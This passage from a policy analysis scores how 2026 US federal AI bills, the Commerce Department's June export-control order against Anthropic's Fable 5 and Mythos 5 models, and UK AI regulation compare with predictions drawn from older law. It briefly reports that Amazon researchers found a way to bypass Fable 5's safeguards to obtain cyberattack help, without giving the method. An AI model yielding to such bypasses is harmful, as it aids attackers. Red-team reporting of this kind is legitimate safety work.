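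The main objection was that the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling, as Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks cross state lines and that only a law written by both parties would survive changes of government. They have a point about the risks, but the burden of complying with different state laws is smaller for frontier AI than for privacy, because only a few companies are large enough to face the heaviest duties and New York had already aligned its law with California's.

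In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws and sorts developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Condition, over the past three years | Main duties |
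|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or started training a frontier model | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess risks continuously |

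Counting spending as well as revenue matters because a young company can train a dangerous model before it sells much. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would count as large under this bill but not under SB 53.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department would write detailed rules and license the organisations that assess the largest developers. The official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. That could become a problem if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less compute, as DeepSeek did in matching other models' ordinary capabilities in 2024. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for giving the official many tasks but establishing the post in a single line of its definitions.

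The bill's most unusual part is its power to stop a model. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
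2. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
3. If the Secretary decides against the developer and makes a full written finding while the provisional order is still in effect, a final order can follow. It lasts up to 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

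An order issued on 1 March would therefore lapse by 15 April, and a final order issued that day would lapse on 14 July unless renewed. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Developers could challenge a final order in federal court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so ignoring one for 45 days could cost $450 million. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might affect its use of export controls, which it applied to Anthropic's models in June.

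This power has a precedent in the law on medicines. If the health secretary finds that a drug is an "imminent hazard", the secretary can suspend its approval at once and then offer the manufacturer a quick hearing. The government did this with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The bill also limits the licensed assessors' liability using a definition of "willful misconduct" borrowed from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments from lawsuits.

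These borrowings are good evidence that drafters reuse earlier templates, but they would have been little help to a forecaster. American law contains so many emergency powers that whatever Congress drafted was bound to resemble one of them. In 2020, it was harder to predict whether Congress would consider an emergency power over software at all.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's, but the sponsors' summary mentions no three-year limit. The Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how companies use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the Act targets.

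According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the narrower wording won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining preemption and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The California and New York laws that the bill would displace both began as attempts to stop dangerous models, but the governors removed that power. The federal bill would restore it while preventing the states from adding it themselves.

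### Other proposals in Congress

In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It was one of several proposals that year to give the federal government this kind of power.

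In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have.

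The Senate plan would combine two kinds of product law that Congress has usually kept for different products. Its duty of care is familiar from American liability law, which requires manufacturers to take reasonable care. The power to block a release is closer to how the US regulates medicines.

Also in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for mandatory standards set by the government, independent testing and a federal minimum that would leave states free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because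 outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

The SAFE AI Act takes the opposite approach to state law and would let states adopt stronger protections. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy is a Utah Republican, so support for state laws is not confined to Democrats.

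| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could do or stop | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Federal and state attorneys general would enforce the rules | Seek fines of up to $1 million a day | No state laws on developing models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend development, release or internal use | Overrides state duties on catastrophic risk |
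| Senate talks, September | Not agreed | Block the release of unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's bill, October | A court, at the government's request | Block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Federal government | Stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger | States can go further |

Some supporters of federal rules draw on other precedents. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. It also proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as at major banks and nuclear plants. In 2020, a forecaster could have used those regimes to predict a strict federal licensing system for AI, but had little reason then to treat language models like nuclear material.

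### After the November elections

Congress passed none of these proposals before the elections. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned AI's effect on electricity bills. Earlier, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) had found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do so quickly.

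Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democratic leaders will then choose which bills reach a vote. That makes a law that keeps state powers more likely, but most bills still need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. He has ordered his officials to sue states over their AI laws, so he may not accept a bill that protects those laws.

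### Does the privacy deadlock repeat?

Congress tried and failed to pass a general privacy law after 2020. In July 2022 a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, after Republicans accepted limited private lawsuits and Democrats accepted preemption of many state laws. Californian politicians objected that the bill would weaken their state's protections, and the House never voted on it. A second attempt, in 2024, failed before the committee voted.

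The AI dispute resembles this in its most important respect. Both parties want some federal rules, but the bills that have gone furthest would override a law that California wants to keep. Supporters of state laws have no reason to give them up for a weaker federal law, while many Republicans and companies see preemption as the main benefit of a federal law.

The FRONTIER Act also differs from the privacy bills in ways that make a deal more likely. It covers only catastrophic risks from a few companies, while a general privacy law affects almost every business in the country. The act's sponsors narrowed its preemption of state law within two months of publishing their draft. The privacy bills also had to settle who could sue, which has not been a central dispute over frontier AI. The incidents of summer 2026 also put more pressure on Congress than most data breaches have.

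The AI bills are also much newer. Congress had been debating general privacy law for two decades by 2020, but serious proposals for frontier AI date only from about 2023. Only about 2% of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, so a forecaster who knew nothing about privacy legislation would also have predicted no frontier AI statute by 2026. The lack of a statute is therefore weak evidence that AI law follows the pattern of privacy law. The dispute over preemption is better evidence, because privacy law predicted both the subject of the dispute and the result.

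### Scoring the American legislation

| Feature | Prediction from older law | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | State statutes, with no general federal one | State statutes, with no general federal one | 1 |
| Target | Uses of AI | Models above 10^26 operations | 0 |
| Timing | After harm | Publication duties by release, lawsuits after harm | ½ |
| Who decides | Sector agencies, state officials and courts | State officials and courts for frontier laws, sector agencies elsewhere | 1 |
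| Power to stop | No | No such power in the state laws | 1 |

The older regimes score 3½ out of 5. Timing gets only half a point because a Californian developer must publish its report by the time it releases a model, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The EU's similar duties counted as rules that apply before release. The score for power to stop covers only legislation on frontier AI, not export controls or other powers the government already had.

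The prediction would also have failed on that last point if Newsom had signed SB 1047, which would have let California's attorney general ask a court to block a model. His veto was partly due to the influence of an industry based in the state, and older privacy and product law did not guarantee it.

If passed by Congress, the FRONTIER Act would break the pattern most clearly. It would add a federal statute, give the Commerce Department a leading role and let it suspend a model before any harm occurred. The Act would score 0 on legal form and power to stop, and ½ on who decides, reducing the total to 1. The SAFE AI Act would also break the pattern on federal legislation and power to stop, but would keep the states' role in setting rules. The Senate plan would go furthest on timing if its power to block a release became a routine check on every advanced model, as with medicines, rather than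 an emergency measure.

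## The US export-control order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

American law on privacy, telecoms, product safety and biotechnology gave no reason to expect the federal government to take a frontier model off the market. Under those laws, officials either act after harm occurs or review particular goods, such as medicines and engineered crops, before sale. Congress also had not given anyone a specific power to block a model, though several bills would do so.

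On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The department used export controls, which require a licence before sensitive goods, software or know-how reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

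### From launch to restoration

In April, Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with a limited group of companies, warning that its ability to find software flaws made wider release too risky. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the planned launch several times and that officials had not objected.

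The government was concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way to do this. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The dates given below for the launch, the order and its withdrawal come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

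| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
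| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The controls lasted 18 days, six times as long as Fable 5 had been on the market. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 in the partial clearance of 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to a copy of the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

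### How a private letter can stop a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could also have military uses. The department normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. It can also send one company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, requiring a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation.

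Lutnick's letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The second, from the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

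Neither power mentions people inside the United States. Export law covers them through "deemed exports", which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If someone in America releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. For example, a California chip company that shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer on a work visa has exported them to Canada, even if the designs never leave the building. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

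The same rule, applied to a chatbot, would require a licence for a customer in Lyon, a French student in Boston and an Indian engineer at Anthropic's own offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply that evening only by shutting everyone out, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use the models.

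### Routine tool, unusual reach

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has regularly sent private letters like this one to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about sales to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign national in every country, including close allies. The military-intelligence rule he cited concerns only a short list of countries.

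The order was also new in treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied on these opinions for years, and the department still had them on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that lawmakers did not think the department already had that power, though Congress sometimes legislates just to settle a doubt.

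The department could reply that access can reveal a model's abilities. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, given how the rules treat ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the program to a foreign national in America is not a deemed export.

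Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considered the argument that a model's answers could be controlled technology even if the model itself were not. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and they already cover some tools for cyberattacks, so an answer explaining how to build such a tool could qualify. This argument fits the security concern better, but most answers from Fable 5 had nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify cutting off all of them, the government would have to show that the model's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about that.

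The law is clearest on a model's weights, the numbers that make it work and that anyone with enough computing power could copy and run. Users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, so a control limited to weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. The worldwide shutdown therefore depended on the weakest part of the legal case.

Rozenshtein judged the legal basis plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what the company wanted the court to undo.

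### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that he feared the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence. Two days after the order, David Sacks, a White House adviser who had earlier led the administration's AI policy, said publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly after he refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

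Anthropic made three main objections in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. Finally, it said the government had given no written details of its concern. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

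On the technical point, most of the public evidence favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company. Anthropic's later tests found that several weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who had read the report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. But officials may have had information they did not share. They could also reasonably worry more about a bypass of Fable 5 than about the same bypass of a weaker model, because a broader bypass found later would expose greater abilities in Fable 5.

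### Was Anthropic singled out?

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American business. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that Sacks had called the company "woke" and accused it of using fear to win favourable regulation. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events had proved the Pentagon right to expel Anthropic.

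Sacks denied any connection. An administration official told Axios that other public models did not exceed Mythos's level, and that any future model at or above that level would have to go through the government. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic had also spent months describing its own model as dangerous, which made the government's fears easier to defend.

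OpenAI had better relations with the White House than Anthropic did, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. This suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with penalties three days after launching its own model. The feud may have affected how harshly officials acted even if it did not cause their concern.

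### What the government has not disclosed

The public knows the contents of the June letters mainly because journalists obtained copies. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what technical tests supported the order, whether the department had examined other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had given public notice and consulted other agencies, as the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

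Under the settlement, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on releases of current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the specific terms remain secret and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The June letters set no criteria for reimposing them and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

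### Executive action on AI since 2023

President Biden had already applied an older emergency law to AI. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets a president make companies put government orders first and collect information about industries that matter for defence. In March 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. In October 2023 Biden used its information powers in Executive Order 14110. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a model. Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rules.

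In its last week in office, the Biden administration had also issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited chip exports and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The June 2026 order went further in one important respect, because the diffusion rule covered copies of a model's weights but not ordinary use over the internet.

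Trump signed an executive order on frontier models ten days before the action against Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by praising the administration for removing bureaucratic constraints on developers. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to certain new models. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that an almost identical draft was ready in late May, but the White House postponed it after inviting AI executives to the signing.

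BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes two notable changes that resulted from the delay. The final order gave the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, down from 90 in the draft, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom others must consult. The order expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence.

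Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models the arrangement covers. The administration finished its testing framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, CBS News reported. Sharing a model is officially voluntary, but developers know that the government issued an export-control order against Anthropic's models after the company declined an informal request to withdraw one.

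### Did inheritance fail?

The June order would have seemed very unlikely to anyone who saw the administration as hands-off. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, dropped the diffusion rule, and told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. But these were one administration's recent policies, and none of them reduced the powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department in 2018. The surprise shows that a president's stated preferences are a poor guide to what officials will do in an emergency. It is weaker evidence against the idea that AI rules follow from older law.

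The stronger evidence against inheritance comes from the four regimes this test uses, which are privacy, telecoms, product safety and biotechnology. A forecaster who had studied only these would not have predicted the Commerce Department's role, the use of a private letter, or the worldwide withdrawal of a model.

The alternative reading is that they had studied the wrong law. By the end of 2020, there were several signs that export controls could reach AI:

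- In the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption software, though it later gave up most of the limits.
- In November 2018 the Commerce Department listed AI among the emerging technologies it might control under the new act.
- In January 2020 it required a licence to export certain neural-network software for analysing satellite images anywhere except Canada.
- In September 2020 it sent private letters to American suppliers of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

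The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited came in January 2021, slightly too late for the test, but a similar rule on military uses was already in force. This reading also fits Mahoney and Thelen's account of conversion, because export-control law leaves much discretion to the officials who apply it.

Officials had few realistic alternatives for stopping a model within hours, and each had a serious drawback. This weakens the objection, which also applied to the FRONTIER Act, that American law has so many emergency powers that some precedent was bound to fit. According to the Harvard essay, the emergency economic powers and the 2019 order in this table fit even worse than export controls.

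| Existing power | What it is for | Drawback for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Licensing exports, by private letter if necessary | Remote access may not be an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | Blocking foreign transactions in a declared emergency | Exempts "informational materials" |
| Executive order on technology supply chains, 2019 | Keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the US | Aimed at imports |
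| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Directing production and collecting information | Not designed to take products off the market |

A forecaster who had worked through this list could have correctly predicted that if the federal government wanted to stop a model quickly, it would probably use export controls, and the Commerce Department would decide. That prediction would not have helped much in estimating how likely the government was to act, which depended on a warning from the chief executive of one of Anthropic's investors, a damaged relationship and a model with unusual hacking skills.

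Export-control law would also have misled a careful reader on one point, because the department's opinions since 2009 suggested that customers abroad could keep using a model over the internet even if its weights were controlled. The earlier rules were therefore a good guide to which power officials would use, but a poor guide to how far they would stretch it. I expect the same pattern in other areas of law that courts rarely test, because little stops officials from changing an interpretation under pressure.

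### Scoring the order

| Feature | The June order | Four regimes' prediction | Score | Export-control prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive letter under a 2018 statute | Statutes | 0 | Executive action under a statute | 1 |
| Target | Two named models, including remote access | Uses of AI | 0 | Controlled technology, but not remote access | ½ |
| Timing | After release, before any publicly known harm | After harm | ½ | Before export | ½ |
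| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Sector agencies, state officials and courts | 0 | Commerce Department | 1 |
| Power to stop | Yes | No | 0 | Yes | 1 |

The four regimes score ½ out of 5, well below the roughly 1.8 expected from random guessing. Export-control law scores 4, but that result is weaker evidence because this body of law was chosen after the event. The scores also describe an order that the Commerce Department withdrew after 18 days. The department kept the power to issue another, so a developer planning a release in December 2026 still had to allow for one.

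## The UK: sector regulators, a testing institute and no frontier AI law

At the end of 2020, British law supported four predictions about how the UK would govern AI. Parliament might pass a general statute, like the EU-derived laws on personal data and product safety. It might put AI under a strong independent regulator, as in telecoms, or under a licensing body, as in embryo research. Or ministers might leave existing regulators to apply broad principles, as in finance.

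By December 2026 the UK had done something close to the last of these. It had also set up a state institute that tests frontier models with their developers' consent, but had no law on frontier AI.

### The older regimes

Most British law on data protection and product safety came from the EU. The UK kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it stopped following EU rules at the end of 2020, and the Information Commissioner enforces it. The UK also kept the EU's pre-sale product checks and recall powers. A forecaster could have expected a similar AI statute, but ministers had promised to use Brexit to depart from EU rules. Data protection law also gave them a reason not to write a new statute. A witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, that the GDPR is technology-neutral and so already applies across all sectors.

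Telecoms law suggested that AI would get a powerful regulator. The government created a telecoms regulator, Oftel, when it privatised British Telecom in 1984, and in 2003 merged it with four other bodies to form Ofcom. Ofcom can fine a telecoms company up to 10% of its turnover and can suspend its services for serious, repeated breaches. Companies do not need an individual licence to run a network, so Ofcom mostly acts after a breach. On 15 December 2020 the government confirmed that Ofcom would also regulate harmful content online, a recent example of the regulator taking on a new technology.

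Financial regulation relies on broad principles. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to act with integrity and treat customers fairly, and it can fine a firm for breaking a principle even if no detailed rule covers what the firm did. Workplace safety law is similar. A 1974 act requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" and leaves much of the detail to guidance. Regulators can apply this approach to AI without a new agency. The FCA would deal with a bank's lending model, and the Health and Safety Executive with a factory's robots.

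### The Warnock report and embryo research

The UK took its rules on genetically modified crops from the EU but developed its own approach to embryo research. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in Oldham in 1978, when no British law covered embryos outside the body. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, and their 1984 report proposed, as a compromise, that scientists be allowed to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation under licence from a new statutory authority. The first sign of the body's axis appears at about 14 days, and Warnock valued a limit that anyone could check by counting.

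The compromise nearly failed in February 1985, when MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have prevented embryo research. The bill's opponents stopped it by using up the debating time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and approved research without legal power. Parliament passed a law in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took over in 1991.

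A scientist who wants a research licence must show that the project serves a purpose listed in the law and needs human embryos. Outside experts review the application, inspectors visit the laboratory, and a committee decides. Embryo research without a licence is a crime. The authority's chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, which keeps the profession from regulating itself. In 2016 the authority allowed a team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in embryos.

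An AI regulator of this kind would license the training of powerful models and inspect the companies that build them, regardless of the models' intended use.

| Feature | EU-derived data and product law | Telecoms | Embryo research | Finance and other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | General statute | Statute | Statute | Binding principles under existing statutes |
| Target | Products and uses of data | Services | The technology itself | Uses in each sector |
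| Timing | Before sale for products, during use for data | After a breach | Before research starts | After a breach |
| Who decides | A general regulator | One strong regulator | A specialised licensing body | Existing regulators |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only uses within a sector |

In 2020, the strongest case was for predicting that the UK would rely on sector regulators, because this required no new law from a government that wanted less regulation than the EU. A House of Lords committee had also recommended this approach for AI in 2018. The test excludes the committee's report, as it excluded the Commission's White Paper, but a forecaster could easily have found the report.

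### Principles without legal force

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper with five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. The government told existing regulators to apply them using their current powers. Unlike the FCA's principles, these had no legal force. The government considered requiring regulators to take account of them but put that off.

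Ministers asked 14 regulators to publish their plans by the end of April 2024 and provided £10 million to build their skills, or about £714,000 each if shared equally. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes a Commons committee's calculation that each share would equal about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. The committee still considered the sectoral approach right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

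Labour kept this approach after taking office in 2024. In April 2026, its AI minister said in a written answer to Parliament that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Parliamentary committees have become less satisfied with this approach. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law "patchy and confused" and finds that no single body coordinates the regulators. It also criticises developers' ability to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often know less about the risks. According to the law firm HFW, the Treasury Committee found that financial regulators left firms to work out how existing rules apply to AI.

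Ministers have also been slow to use a power they already hold. They can put suppliers that the financial system depends on, which could include AI companies, under the supervision of financial regulators. As of January 2026 they had not done so, according to MLex's *UK govt, regulators 'not doing enough' on AI risks in finance* (2026).

### The AI Security Institute

The sectoral approach did not provide for a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells it to every sector. Within months of the white paper, Sunak's government set up a taskforce on frontier AI. At a 2023 UK parliamentary hearing, a committee chair suggested to the AI minister that the government's emphasis had moved from opportunity to safety after it created the taskforce.

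The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes it as the first state-sponsored organisation of its kind. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has more than a hundred technical experts and had tested over 30 models by April 2026. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

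The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. Leading developers agreed at the 2023 summit to let governments test models before release, but Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the institute had still been unable to get some models in time. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that if the institute found a serious danger a week before a launch, it could advise the developer to fix it but could not require a fix or a delay.

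### Labour's promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers first planned a short bill that would have required developers to submit large models to the institute for testing. According to the campaign group ControlAI, the government also promised to turn the institute into a statutory body.

Keir Starmer's government delayed the bill in early 2025, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration and to avoid discouraging AI companies. It then considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which musicians and publishers were fighting over with the technology industry. Starmer left office in the summer of 2026 without introducing either bill.

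His successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, moved to the Cabinet Office and a new business department and gained a seat at cabinet. At Labour's conference that autumn, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who considers this an overstatement. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their material without permission, but that is not a ban on training. Copyright law would in any case not restrict models that companies train abroad and sell in the UK.

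Parliament has passed one relevant law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026. According to Rough, it lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used the power by October.

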